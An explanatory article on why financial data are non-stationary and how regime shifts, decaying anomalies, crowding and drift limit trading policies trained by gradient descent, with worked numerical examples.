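# Non-stationary financial data and the limits of learned trading policies

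## What does it mean for financial data to be non-stationary?

A series of measurements is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. Financial data are non-stationary because the typical size of price moves, the way assets move together, and the weak patterns that help predict returns all change from decade to decade, and sometimes from month to month. This matters for learned trading policies, which are rules fitted to old market data that turn new market information into positions to hold. These policies range from small regressions to neural networks with millions of parameters, but all depend on the future resembling the past in some respect.

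### Prices and returns

Researchers mostly study returns rather than prices. A return is the percentage change in a price over a period such as a day or a month, so a share that goes from 100 to 110 has a return of 10%. Many papers instead use the log return, the difference between the logarithms of the two prices (here 9.53%), because the log returns for successive days add up to the log return for the whole period.

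The simplest model of why prices wander is the random walk, in which tomorrow's price equals today's price plus an unpredictable step. Take an index that starts at 100 and moves up or down by one point a day on the toss of a fair coin. Nothing pulls it back towards 100, so the steps accumulate. The standard deviation of its level grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 10 points after 100 days and 20 after 400. The level is therefore non-stationary, but the daily changes are stationary because their distribution is the same every day, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point.

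Real markets look much like this at first sight. In his Nobel lecture, *Risk and Volatility*, Engle (2004) examined the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January 1963 to November 2003. The index climbed from 63 to 1,035, so its average level in the 1960s would have been a useless guide to its level in 2000. Its daily returns stayed scattered around zero throughout, with a mean of 0.03% and a standard deviation of 0.94%.

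A series of returns r(t) is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of the returns on any set of dates stays the same when all the dates are moved forward by h days, for every h. Weak stationarity requires only that the mean and variance stay constant and that the correlation between r(t) and r(t+k) depend on the gap k alone. The coin-toss index is not even weakly stationary, because its variance after t days is t.

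### Clusters and heavy tails

Returns look more stationary than prices, but they have well-known irregularities of their own. Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, listed eleven "stylised facts", patterns that recur across many assets, markets and periods. Some were known decades earlier. Benoit Mandelbrot described the unusual distribution of commodity price changes in the 1960s (Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy, 2025, *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*).

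One of Cont's facts is volatility clustering. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, and large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. In the mid-1990s the S&P 500 was so calm that people debated whether a permanent era of low volatility had arrived, but Engle notes that volatility reached very high levels from 1998 on. *GARCH 101* (Engle, 2001) estimates how much a million-dollar portfolio of US shares and bonds could lose on its worst day in a hundred, as of March 2000. The estimate was $22,477 based on ten years of history, but $35,159 based on the first twelve weeks of 2000.

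Financial returns also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme returns occur far more often than a normal distribution (the bell curve) allows. Kurtosis, a measure of how much weight sits in the extremes, equals 3 for a normal distribution. Engle found a kurtosis of 41 for his forty years of S&P 500 returns, due in large part to the crash of October 1987, and still 6.8 for the years from 1990. Gopikrishnan and colleagues (1999) estimated that the probability of an S&P 500 move larger than x falls off roughly as x to the power of minus three, and found similar results for the Japanese and Hong Kong indices. Under that law, a six-standard-deviation move is eight times rarer than a three-standard-deviation one, whereas under a normal distribution it is more than a million times rarer.

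These patterns have held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023) tested all eleven on the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones index between October 2018 and March 2019, after automated trading had transformed the market Cont knew, and found clear support for eight. Safari and colleagues, using data going back to 1871 as well as two cryptocurrencies, found support for seven and mixed evidence on several others. But because each market has only one history, they estimate the correlation between today's return and a later one by averaging over the whole series, and that average is meaningful only if the series is stationary.

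### Volatility that varies by a fixed rule

Clusters and heavy tails do not prove that returns are non-stationary. A process can swing between calm and storm for ever under rules that never change. Engle's ARCH model of 1982 (the letters stand for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, or variance that depends on its own recent past) describes just such a process, and his student Tim Bollerslev generalised it in 1986 as GARCH. In the common version the forecast variance for tomorrow is

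h(t+1) = ω + α·e(t)² + β·h(t),

where h(t) is the forecast made for today, e(t) is the surprise in today's return, and ω, α and β are constants that the analyst estimates from data. This amounts to a weighted average of a long-run variance, yesterday's forecast and today's news. Engle gives an example in which the long-run daily standard deviation is 1%, yesterday's forecast was 2%, and today's surprise turned out to be 3%. With weights of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.08 on the squares of those numbers, the forecast for tomorrow is 2.08%. If nothing dramatic follows, the forecasts drift back towards 1%.

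In a GARCH(1,1) model, the long-run variance, ω/(1 − α − β), is constant. The series is therefore stationary even though its volatility changes from day to day, and one set of estimated parameters should work for all periods.

In *Is GARCH(1,1) as good a model...* (2003), the statistician Cătălin Stărică fitted GARCH(1,1), which forecasts volatility by a fixed rule, to S&P 500 returns from 1995 to 2003. For next-day forecasts, it did about as well as a simple smoother that assumes no fixed rule and only measures the current level of volatility. It failed at longer horizons. The fitted constants implied a long-run volatility of 35% a year, compared with a measured 19%, and the squared error of its year-ahead forecasts was more than four times that of a forecast from plain historical volatility. Using data from 1957 to 2003, he rejected the hypothesis that a single GARCH process had generated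 the returns, because the model's constants changed significantly over that period.

Some of that mismatch may be imprecision. In Stărică's fit α and β sum to 0.995, so the long-run variance has 0.005 in its denominator, and a sum of 0.990 instead would have halved it. He also examined one member of a large family of models on two closely related US indices. Still, Stărică and Granger (2005), in *Nonstationarities in stock returns*, reached a similar view with over seventy years of S&P 500 data: most of the movement lay in shifts of the long-run variance, the quantity that GARCH holds fixed, and forecasts that allowed for the shifts beat those from a GARCH model. (Clive Granger had shared the 2003 Nobel prize with Engle.)

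The line between a change in the rules and a swing under fixed rules isn't sharp, because any change can be redescribed as a swing in a larger process whose rules are fixed, provided that process is rich enough. Researchers call a stretch in which a market's behaviour is roughly stable a regime. A model can learn the larger process from a record of hundreds of calm and stormy regimes, but not from one or two examples of a change. The rules have then changed for practical purposes, which makes regimes that occur once in a generation the difficult ones.

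### Correlations that change sign

The relation between shares and government bonds is a clear example of non-stationarity. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2026), in *Bond-Stock Comovements*, measured how much US, British and European bonds moved for each move in local shares. In the late twentieth century the two tended to rise and fall together. From around 2000, bonds tended to gain when shares fell, as in 2008, when those gains reduced losses for investors who held both. Molenaar, Sénéchal and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence on the Stock–Bond Correlation*, put the average US correlation at 0.35 for 1970–1999 and −0.29 for 2000–2023. They calculated that, with each asset's volatility held constant, a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have a volatility of 10.5% a year at the first correlation and 8.4% at the second.

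A policy fitted to data from 2000 to 2021 would have treated bonds as a hedge against falling shares. In 2023–2025, bonds and shares were positively correlated again in all the regions that Campbell and colleagues studied, though they think it too early to say whether this will last. Allianz's *When bonds stop hedging equities* (2026) gives a more alarming picture, with a correlation of +0.77 since mid-2022, but a figure for one short episode isn't directly comparable with averages over decades. Molenaar and colleagues traced the US series back to 1875 and found strongly negative correlations only in the early 1930s, the late 1950s and most of the 2000s. Ten or even twenty years of data can therefore come entirely from one regime, and many trading models train on less.

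### The small predictable part

A trading policy most needs the part of the return that information available today can predict, and that part is tiny. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, note that forecasts of monthly stock-market returns from economic indicators usually explain less than 5% of the variance. The ratio of the predictable part to the unpredictable part, called the signal-to-noise ratio, is far lower in finance than in image recognition or weather forecasting.

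The predictable part of returns also changes over time. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables that earlier papers had proposed as predictors of the equity premium, the return on shares over safe assets. With data up to the end of 2021, more than a third were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, on the data used to fit them. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample, on data not used to fit them, though a handful still worked.

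Some of those predictors may never have worked, and their early success may have been luck. Coqueret and Laguerre studied the changing link between predictors and returns more directly. They regressed monthly US market returns on fourteen economic indicators and recent returns, using a 15-year window that moved forward a month at a time, then used an algorithm to search the coefficients for breaks. It found the strongest in December 1982 and others in November 1963 and January 2002. The dates deserve some caution because neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months, so the estimates would drift smoothly even if the true link were constant. The number of breaks also depended on a minimum spacing that the researchers chose.

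Researchers dispute whether returns are predictable in short bursts. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, reported short periods in which standard indicators forecast US returns, separated by long periods in which they did not. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication*, found that the method had let future data leak into the forecasts, and that correcting this overturned most of the conclusions. Timmermann and colleagues, in *Reply to Replication Study*, presented new estimates and maintained that the pockets fit a theory in which investors update their expectations slowly. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) later ran 19,440 variations of the original method and found that the results depended on seemingly minor choices and that predictability had declined significantly in recent decades. The data leak is a serious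 flaw and leaves the case for exploitable pockets weak.

### Why volatility is easier to forecast than direction

Engle's lecture shows that the correlation between one day's S&P 500 return and a later day's has almost always been too small to distinguish from zero since 1990. But the correlations between squared returns, which keep the size of a return and drop its sign, are all positive and significant. In his million-dollar portfolio, the correlation between squared returns was 0.21 for days one apart and still 0.08 for days fifteen apart.

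Large price moves come close together partly because wars, elections and financial crises produce many announcements close together, but this clustering doesn't show whether the next announcement will be good or bad. Competition among traders also tends to remove predictable rises and falls. If traders could see that a price would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the rise would happen today. Knowing that tomorrow will be turbulent gives them no reason to buy rather than sell, so trading does not remove the clustering in the same way.

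Direction is also harder to measure than volatility. If daily returns have a mean of 0.03% and a standard deviation of 0.94%, it takes nearly sixteen years of data for the mean to be two standard errors above zero. One year is enough to estimate volatility to within roughly a tenth of its value, even with fairly heavy tails. A small directional effect may therefore change before there is enough data to measure it.

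### Two ways for the data to change

Let x stand for what a model sees, such as recent returns and interest rates, and y for the return that follows. The joint distribution of the two splits into

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

the distribution of the inputs multiplied by the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. Either factor can change. A change in P(x) alone is covariate shift. A change in P(y | x), the link from inputs to returns, is concept drift, which Coqueret and Laguerre call posterior drift.

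Suppose a policy buys an index after a bad day. It was trained on ten calm years of data, in which each 1% fall was followed on average by a 0.1% rebound the next day, and falls of more than 3% were very rare. Then a crisis brings falls of 7% or 8%, but the average rebound is still 0.1% for every 1% of fall. This is covariate shift, because the size of the falls has changed but their relationship to the rebound has not. A linear rule would still predict the average rebound correctly. A neural network might not, because it had almost no training examples of falls that large, and its output for them depends on arbitrary details of how it was fitted.

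Suppose instead that falls keep their usual size, but each 1% fall is followed on average by a further 0.1% fall. This change is called concept drift. After a 2% drop, the policy predicts +0.2%, but the average result is −0.2%. The inputs look normal, so an analyst who monitors only the inputs gets no warning. Detecting the change from losses is also slow. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, it takes about 25 such drops to distinguish the two averages at two standard errors, or about four years at six drops a year.

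### How a model is trained and tested

Training starts from a set of past examples, each pairing an input x with the outcome y that followed. The stretch of history they come from is the training window. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ, and a loss function L(θ) that scores how badly its outputs fit the examples, for instance by the average squared error. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which a small change in θ would raise the loss fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times:

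θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step. The loss need not be a forecasting error. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, trained networks on daily futures prices to output a position between −1 (a full bet on a fall) and +1 (a full bet on a rise), and used the trading result itself as the score.

Training lowers the average loss on past examples, but a trader cares about the loss on future ones. With enough examples, the two losses converge if past and future examples come from the same distribution P(x, y). Coqueret and Laguerre point out that most theoretical results in machine learning depend on this identical-distribution assumption. When P(y | x) has changed, extra data from before the change only make the estimate of the old relationship between x and y more precise.

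The usual score for a trading rule is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (the return on a safe short-term loan to the government) divided by the volatility of returns. Analysts convert a daily ratio to an annual one by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. Engle's figures for the S&P 500 give an annual ratio of about 0.5 before subtracting the risk-free rate. Like the returns it is calculated from, the ratio is non-stationary. Allianz estimates that for a standard portfolio of shares and bonds it has fallen from a long-run 0.47 to 0.14.

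A backtest simulates how a rule would have done on past data. In a walk-forward test, the researcher trains the model on data from 2000 to 2009, for example, and simulates its trades in 2010, then retrains it on 2001 to 2010 and simulates 2011, and so on. Every simulated trade therefore comes after the data used to train the model. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers commonly shuffle all the examples and set aside a random fifth for testing. With market data, shuffling would put days from just before and just after each test day into the training set. The model would already have been trained on data from every regime in the test, so the test would not measure how well it handles the changes that a live trader has to face.

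## Why do market patterns change or disappear?

Market patterns change for several reasons, and the reason affects whether old data is still useful. The economy moves between growth and recession. Regulators and exchanges change the rules of trading, and technology changes its speed and cost. Traders discover a pattern and compete its profit away. When some traders have to sell, they can also push prices against others who hold similar positions.

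### Regimes in the economy

The standard model of switching between regimes comes from Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, who treated US economic growth as the product of two regimes that nobody observes directly. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives a simple version, in which growth in quarter t is

y(t) = m(s) + ε(t),

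where s is the current regime, m(s) is the average growth in that regime, and ε(t) is random noise. Each quarter the economy stays in its regime with a fixed probability, regardless of how long it has been there.

Using the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates for US recessions from 1947 to 2004, Hamilton reports average growth of 4.5% a year in expansions and −1.2% in recessions. An expansion continued into the next quarter 95% of the time, and a recession 78% of the time. These transition probabilities determine how long each regime lasts on average. A recession ends with probability 0.22 each quarter, so it lasts 1/0.22, or about 4.5, quarters. An expansion ends with probability 0.05, so it lasts 20 quarters.

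An analyst can infer the regime from growth figures using Bayes' rule. Suppose she is 90% sure that last quarter was an expansion. Before the new figure arrives, the chance that the economy is now in recession is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.78, or about 12%. Then growth comes in at −3%. With noise of 3.5 percentage points, that figure is nearly nine times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so the chance of recession rises to 55%. If growth is −3% again the next quarter, the chance rises to 88%. Hamilton has published such probabilities every quarter since 2005, and they have tracked the NBER's dates well. But they come out about four months after the date they describe, which is late for a trader.

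The estimated durations are less reliable. When Hamilton ignored the NBER's dates and fitted the model to growth figures alone, the probability of staying in an expansion fell from 0.95 to 0.92, which cuts the average expansion from 20 quarters to 12.5. *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example for the Python library statsmodels, refits the 1989 model and gives about 10 quarters. Boldin's *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model* reproduced the 1989 estimates only with the original years, 1952–1984, and particular starting values for the fitting algorithm. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and neither divided the years into expansions and recessions. Hamilton's solution disappeared with a longer sample, so a model of regimes can go out of date like any other fitted model.

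Recent market upheavals also fit poorly into two regimes, expansion and recession. The 2008 banking crisis came with an 18-month recession, and the S&P 500 lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009. In 2020 the pandemic caused the index to fall by a third in under five weeks, but it recovered by August, and the recession lasted two months. In 2022 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate from near zero to above 4% in nine months to fight inflation. Shares and bonds fell together, yet the NBER declared no recession. A model with only these two regimes would have classed 2022 as an expansion, misleading a trader who relied on bonds as a hedge.

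### Rules, technology and market structure

Other changes come from the way people trade. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy on thousands of US shares from 1995 to 2007. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. (Selling short means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less.) The strategy makes money if yesterday's moves partly reverse. They often do, because a large seller can push a price down temporarily. Whoever buys from that seller gains when the price recovers.

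Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Nobody could have earned the 1995 figure, since it required trading nearly 4,800 stocks every day. But Khandani and Lo note that managers of funds using such strategies had seen the same downward trend. They attribute it to competition, better technology, lower volatility and changes in market structure.

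One of those changes was decimalisation. US exchanges mostly quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar until 1997, then in sixteenths, and since 2001 in cents. On a $20 share, the smallest possible gap between the buying and selling prices fell from about 0.6% to 0.05%. Traders who stand ready to buy and sell earn that gap, so they earn less when it narrows. However, three-quarters of the fall in the simulated return had happened by 2000, so the switch to cents can't be the main cause.

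*What Useful Alphas?* (2026) examines a wider set of anomalies, which are patterns that standard theories of risk don't explain. The median anomaly earned about 0.48% a month across all US shares up to 2005, but only about 0.07% after 2005 among the larger companies that make up 90% of the market's value. Part of that gap comes from leaving out small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. The paper attributes the fall over time to publication, decimalisation and automated trading, and reports that returns after 2005 were lower whether or not an anomaly had already been published.

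### Patterns that traders compete away

Traders who foresee a price rise buy ahead of it, and the later gain shrinks. This is concept drift with traders as its cause.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested whether 97 predictors of share returns from 80 published studies weakened after publication. For most predictors, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. The portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month during the original studies' sample periods, 0.402% between the end of those periods and publication (56 months on average), and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compared each predictor with its own returns in the original sample period, the declines were 26% before publication and 58% after it.

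This design helps separate three explanations. If the original result was luck, the return should vanish as soon as the study's data end. If it was a reward for bearing risk, publication should make no difference, because investors will still dislike the risk. If it came from mispriced shares, traders who read the study should reduce it by trading on it. McLean and Pontiff rejected both the hypothesis that returns vanished entirely and the hypothesis that publication changed nothing. They attribute at most 26 percentage points of the fall to luck and at least 32 to trading by people who learned from the studies. The figure for luck is an upper limit because some traders hear of a result before it is published.

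Trading behaviour supports their interpretation. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected shares, and short sellers increased their bets against the predicted losers relative to the predicted winners. The remaining returns were higher in portfolios of shares that were risky or costly to trade.

Later researchers mostly agree that returns fall by about half but disagree about the cause. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), average returns were about 25% lower three years after the original data ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. If the original returns had only been inflated by luck, the decline should have appeared within months. The figures are three-year trailing averages, so even a sudden drop would be spread over three years, but the decline continued for ten. The paper attributes 38 of the 50 percentage points to a real fall in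 expected returns and the rest to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish results inflated by luck.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) weakens the evidence that publication itself makes patterns fade. It compares published predictors with strategies that were statistically significant in the same years, chosen from 29,000 mechanical combinations of accounting figures. The mechanical strategies held up about as well afterwards as the published predictors. Predictors that researchers had explained as rewards for risk declined at least as much as the others, although such rewards should survive publication. Traders may find patterns without help from journals, or a general change in markets may have weakened many patterns at once. McLean and Pontiff's result held after controlling for a general time trend, so publication probably has some effect of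 its own, but its size is uncertain.

Among the 72 anomalies in *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), publication date was the main predictor of decay, and newer anomalies did worse. This may be because traders now copy published ideas faster, or because researchers now search more data and find more patterns that were never real.

Patterns found by machine learning may decay too. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) describes a strategy built on TimesFM, a forecasting network that Google trained on many kinds of time series. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily between early 2023 and early 2025, despite weekly retraining on the latest twelve months of data. The paper attributes the decline to the market absorbing the signals of such models. But the ratio did not drop abruptly after the release of either version of TimesFM, and two years of results from one strategy are too little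 to show whether copying by other traders or a change in market conditions caused the decline.

### Predictors of the whole market

All these portfolios bet on some shares against others. Forecasting the return of the whole market is harder, because there is only one market return each month to learn from.

*A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2008) re-examined well-known predictors of the equity premium, such as dividends and interest rates. It compared forecasts that used only the data available at each date with the average premium up to that date. The predictors had done poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor time the market. In a 2004 version of the paper, Welch and Goyal reported that none beat the historical average and that most would have done harm.

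The usual score for such a test is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the historical average's squared errors).

A score of zero means that the model did no better than the average, and a negative score means that it did worse.

The recent update by Goyal and colleagues found that most newer predictors had also lost their support. A table in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, uses data to 2020 and shows how unstable the relationships were. The coefficient changed sign between the two halves of the sample in 19 of the table's 54 regressions. One predictor, cay, which compares consumption with wealth and income, had a coefficient of 2.64 in the first half and −0.54 in the second, and its out-of-sample R² was −11.57%.

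Sign changes between the two halves of the sample are weaker evidence of a changing market than they seem, because a predictor with no real link to returns would change sign by luck about half the time. They therefore can't establish how many of these relationships ever existed. Other economists have found that simple restrictions, such as ruling out forecasts of a negative equity premium, substantially improve accuracy, which suggests that noisy estimates caused some of the poor results. A few predictors did last, including the ratio of companies' investment to their capital, which kept the same sign in both halves and had an out-of-sample R² of 2.26%.

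### Crowding and forced selling: August 2007

Traders can also disrupt a pattern for a few days without removing it. In early August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. Most of the hardest-hit funds were market-neutral, meaning they balanced the shares they owned with equal short positions, so a market-wide fall should hardly have affected them. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the main markets for shares, bonds and currencies were calm.

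Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they used their simulated strategy as a stand-in. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, a total of 6.85%. That was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the previous year's volatility. On 10 August it gained 5.92%, so it lost only 0.43% over the whole week.

Khandani and Lo think the losses at quantitative stock funds in August 2007 began when one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments. Such a fund would sell the shares it owned and buy back those it had sold short. Other quantitative funds used similar methods and held similar positions, so these trades moved prices against them. Many had borrowed to enlarge their bets, and their losses forced or frightened them into cutting their positions too, which caused further losses. Prices bounced back once the selling stopped,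 but funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

The earlier decline in profits made this worse. The simulated strategy earned 0.57% a day in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed positions more than four times as large, and the 6.85% loss would then have been about 30%. The simulation showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund that traded mainly bonds, nearly collapsed. By 2007, however, trouble in debt markets could spread to quantitative share trading.

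In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that market-makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had probably withdrawn capital starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers to absorb the sales. They call their account tentative because all their evidence is indirect, but the brief loss and rapid rebound fit forced selling much better than a permanent failure of the strategy. A policy trained only on past prices would have had no direct measure of how many other funds held the same shares, which was the main danger.

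### Why some predictability remains

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that traders cannot remove every profitable pattern when information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. Prices then could not reflect the information. In their model, traders become informed until the gain from information just covers its cost, and random trading by others keeps prices from revealing everything.

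If research on a pattern costs a fund $5 million a year, and the fund can invest $500 million before its own trades move prices too much, the pattern must earn 1% a year after trading costs to pay for the research. Competition is therefore unlikely to push the return below that. Consistent with this, the simulated strategy still earned 0.57% a day before costs in 2007 among the smallest tenth of companies, where trading is expensive, but lost 0.04% a day among the largest.

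Lo's 2004 adaptive markets hypothesis treats traders more like competing species than like participants in a stable balance. They learn by trial and error, and those who lose too much leave the market. Prices become more or less predictable depending on the number of competitors, the profits available and how quickly traders adapt. A pattern can therefore fade when many funds exploit it and reappear after they leave. The simulated strategy's daily return rose from 0.31% in 2001 to 0.45% in 2002, which is consistent with the hypothesis, though other causes are possible. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any history of a pattern and doesn't predict when one will fade or reappear.

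### Changes that recur and changes that do not

In the two-regime model, a change is permanent if the probability of staying in the new regime is 1. If that probability is less than 1, the old regime can return (Hamilton, 2005, *Regime-Switching Models*). Hamilton thinks the second assumption is usually more natural, even for changes in government policy. But he notes that most series contain few transitions, which makes the probabilities hard to estimate. The US had only ten recessions from 1947 to 2004, so a model fitted to those years has ten examples of how an expansion ends.

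Recessions and bursts of volatility recur often enough for history to be of some use. The correlation between shares and bonds changes sign much less often. The inflation behind the 2022 rate rises had a precedent around 1980, but many trading models use data that don't go back that far. By contrast, exchanges are unlikely to return to pricing shares in eighths of a dollar, and traders can't unlearn a published result, so data from before such changes describe a market that no longer exists. Forced selling is harder to classify because it has recurred in different markets, hitting bond funds in 1998 and share funds in 2007.

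Even regimes that recur don't repeat exactly. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, found that models trained on long histories did worse than a forecast of zero in the 1990 recession but quite well in the 2001 recession.

Knowing what a crisis looks like also doesn't reveal when the next one will come. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a model that meets the same calm and crisis regimes in use as in training, but in different proportions. The change in its average error is

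(future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis error − calm error).

Suppose a model gets the market's direction wrong on 45% of calm days and 55% of crisis days. If 5% of the training days were crisis days, its average error in training was 45.5%. If 40% of later days are crisis days, its error rises to 49% and its advantage over a coin toss shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 1, even though the patterns within calm and crisis days have not changed.

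Poudel tested a penalty based on this idea on 25 years of global stock indices. When he calculated it using the share of crisis periods that later occurred, it tracked the models' deterioration fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.729. When he used only the training data, the correlation was not significant. Some trading models try to detect the current regime and adjust to it, but in Poudel's data the inputs distinguished crises from calm periods and did not reliably predict how common crises would be.

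## What goes wrong when a model is trained by gradient descent on changing data?

Gradient descent lowers the average loss over its training examples without distinguishing current examples from outdated ones. Better training can reduce the errors caused by the method, but errors caused by the data would cost any learner money, including a linear regression solved exactly in one step.

### Pooled history averages its regimes

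Suppose the policy that buys an index after a bad day is trained on a window that mixes two kinds of market. In rebound markets, which make up 70% of the days, a 1% fall is followed by an average gain of 0.1% the next day. In slide markets, which make up the other 30%, it is followed by an average further loss of 0.1%. If x is the size of today's fall, y is tomorrow's return and b is 0.1, then y = bx plus noise in rebound markets and y = −bx plus noise in slide markets.

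The model has one parameter, w, and forecasts y as w·x. Training starts at w = 0. The rebound days push w towards +b and the slide days push it towards −b, each with a strength proportional to their number and to the distance still to go. If falls are equally large in both kinds of market, the pushes balance when

0.7·(b − w) = 0.3·(b + w), which gives w = 0.4b.

The trained model expects a rebound of 0.04% for each 1% fall, which was not the true average in either kind of market.

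If the policy holds a position equal to its forecast, it earns 0.4b² times the average square of x on each trade in rebound markets and loses the same amount in slide markets. Over the training mix it earns an average of 0.16b² times the average square of x, so a backtest on the pooled history looks profitable. A trader who could tell the two markets apart would earn about six times as much. The policy breaks even if slide markets make up half of the future and loses money if they make up more.

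The smaller group can even determine the sign of w. Squared error weights each day by the square of x, so if falls are three times as large in slide markets, each slide day counts nine times as much as a day in the other group. The solution becomes w = −0.59b, and the policy loses money on 70% of days.

A bigger network helps only if its inputs distinguish the regimes. If slide markets are always turbulent, a network that also receives volatility as an input can learn one rule for calm days and another for turbulent ones. If nothing in the inputs separates the regimes, 0.4bx is the best possible forecast, and gradient descent is not at fault. Poudel proves a harsher limit for models trained only on calm data, using two worlds with identical calm periods but different crises. The training data can't distinguish these worlds, so every learner must do badly in at least one of them, however long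 the calm record is. The unavoidable error grows with the probability of a crisis and shrinks only as crisis data arrive.

### Tracking a moving target

A trader can update the model a little every day instead of pooling past data, so that recent data count for more. The model then has to follow a best answer that keeps changing. The simplest example is estimating an asset's average daily return when that average drifts.

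Let μ(t) be the true mean on day t. It moves each day by a random amount u(t) with variance q. The trader sees only the return r(t) = μ(t) + ε(t), where the noise ε(t) has variance s². Gradient descent on half the squared error gives the update

m(t) = m(t−1) + h·(r(t) − m(t−1)),

where m is the estimate and h is the step size. The weight of an old return falls by a factor of 1 − h each day, so the estimate has a memory of about 1/h days. Subtracting the update from μ(t) shows how the error e(t) = μ(t) − m(t) evolves:

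e(t) = (1 − h)·(e(t−1) + u(t)) − h·ε(t).

Once the process has settled, the variance of the error, V, is the same from one day to the next. The drift and the noise are independent of the previous error, so

V = (1 − h)²·(V + q) + h²·s².

Solving for V and keeping only the terms that matter when h is small gives

V ≈ h·s²/2 + q/(2h).

The term h·s²/2 comes from noise and grows with the step size because a larger step moves the estimate more in response to each day's surprise. The term q/(2h) comes from lag and grows as the step shrinks because the estimate falls further behind the mean. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at h = √q/s, where V = s√q.

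Suppose daily returns have noise of 1% and their mean drifts by a typical 0.001% a day. Over a year, the drift typically shifts the daily mean by about 0.016%, or 4 percentage points when annualised. The best step size is then 0.001, which averages over about the last 1,000 trading days. The typical error in the estimated mean is the square root of 0.001, or 0.032% a day, which is 8% a year and roughly the size of the equity premium. Engle put the average daily return of the S&P 500 at 0.03%, so even with the best step size, a trader can't tell whether the current mean is zero or twice its usual level. A step size ten times too large or too small raises the error to 18% a year.

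When the drift and the noise are normally distributed, the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method from 1960, gives the smallest error possible from past returns alone. On this problem it settles into the same update as gradient descent, with h close to √q/s, so gradient descent does not cause the 8%. Reducing it would require information about the mean from another source.

Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, derive the same two terms for regressions with many coefficients and show that drift in a constant direction causes much more error than a random walk. Random moves partly cancel, so the squared error they cause grows as 1/h, while steady moves add up and the squared error grows as 1/h². The decay of a published trading pattern is a drift of this kind. If a portfolio's expected return falls steadily from 0.58% to 0.28% a month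 over five years, an estimate with a five-year memory is still about 0.47% at the end.

The trade-off also appears in more general settings. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) shows that, for bowl-shaped losses whose single minimum moves, no constant step size can push the combined error from noise and drift towards zero. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) extends the analysis to algorithms that solve a changing equation instead of minimising a changing loss, and also finds one error term that rises with the step size and one that falls.

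The lag caused by momentum, by contrast, comes from the optimiser. Most networks train with some form of momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step (commonly 0.9) to each new one. Each step therefore averages over past gradients, and when the data drift, the older gradients point towards where the minimum used to be. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that the extra lag behind the moving minimum grows without limit as β approaches 1, and that with large β some lag persists however carefully one tunes the other settings. In the paper's simulations of drifting regressions and a small network copying a drifting "teacher" network, more drift or more momentum reliably made tracking worse, while plain gradient descent held up better.

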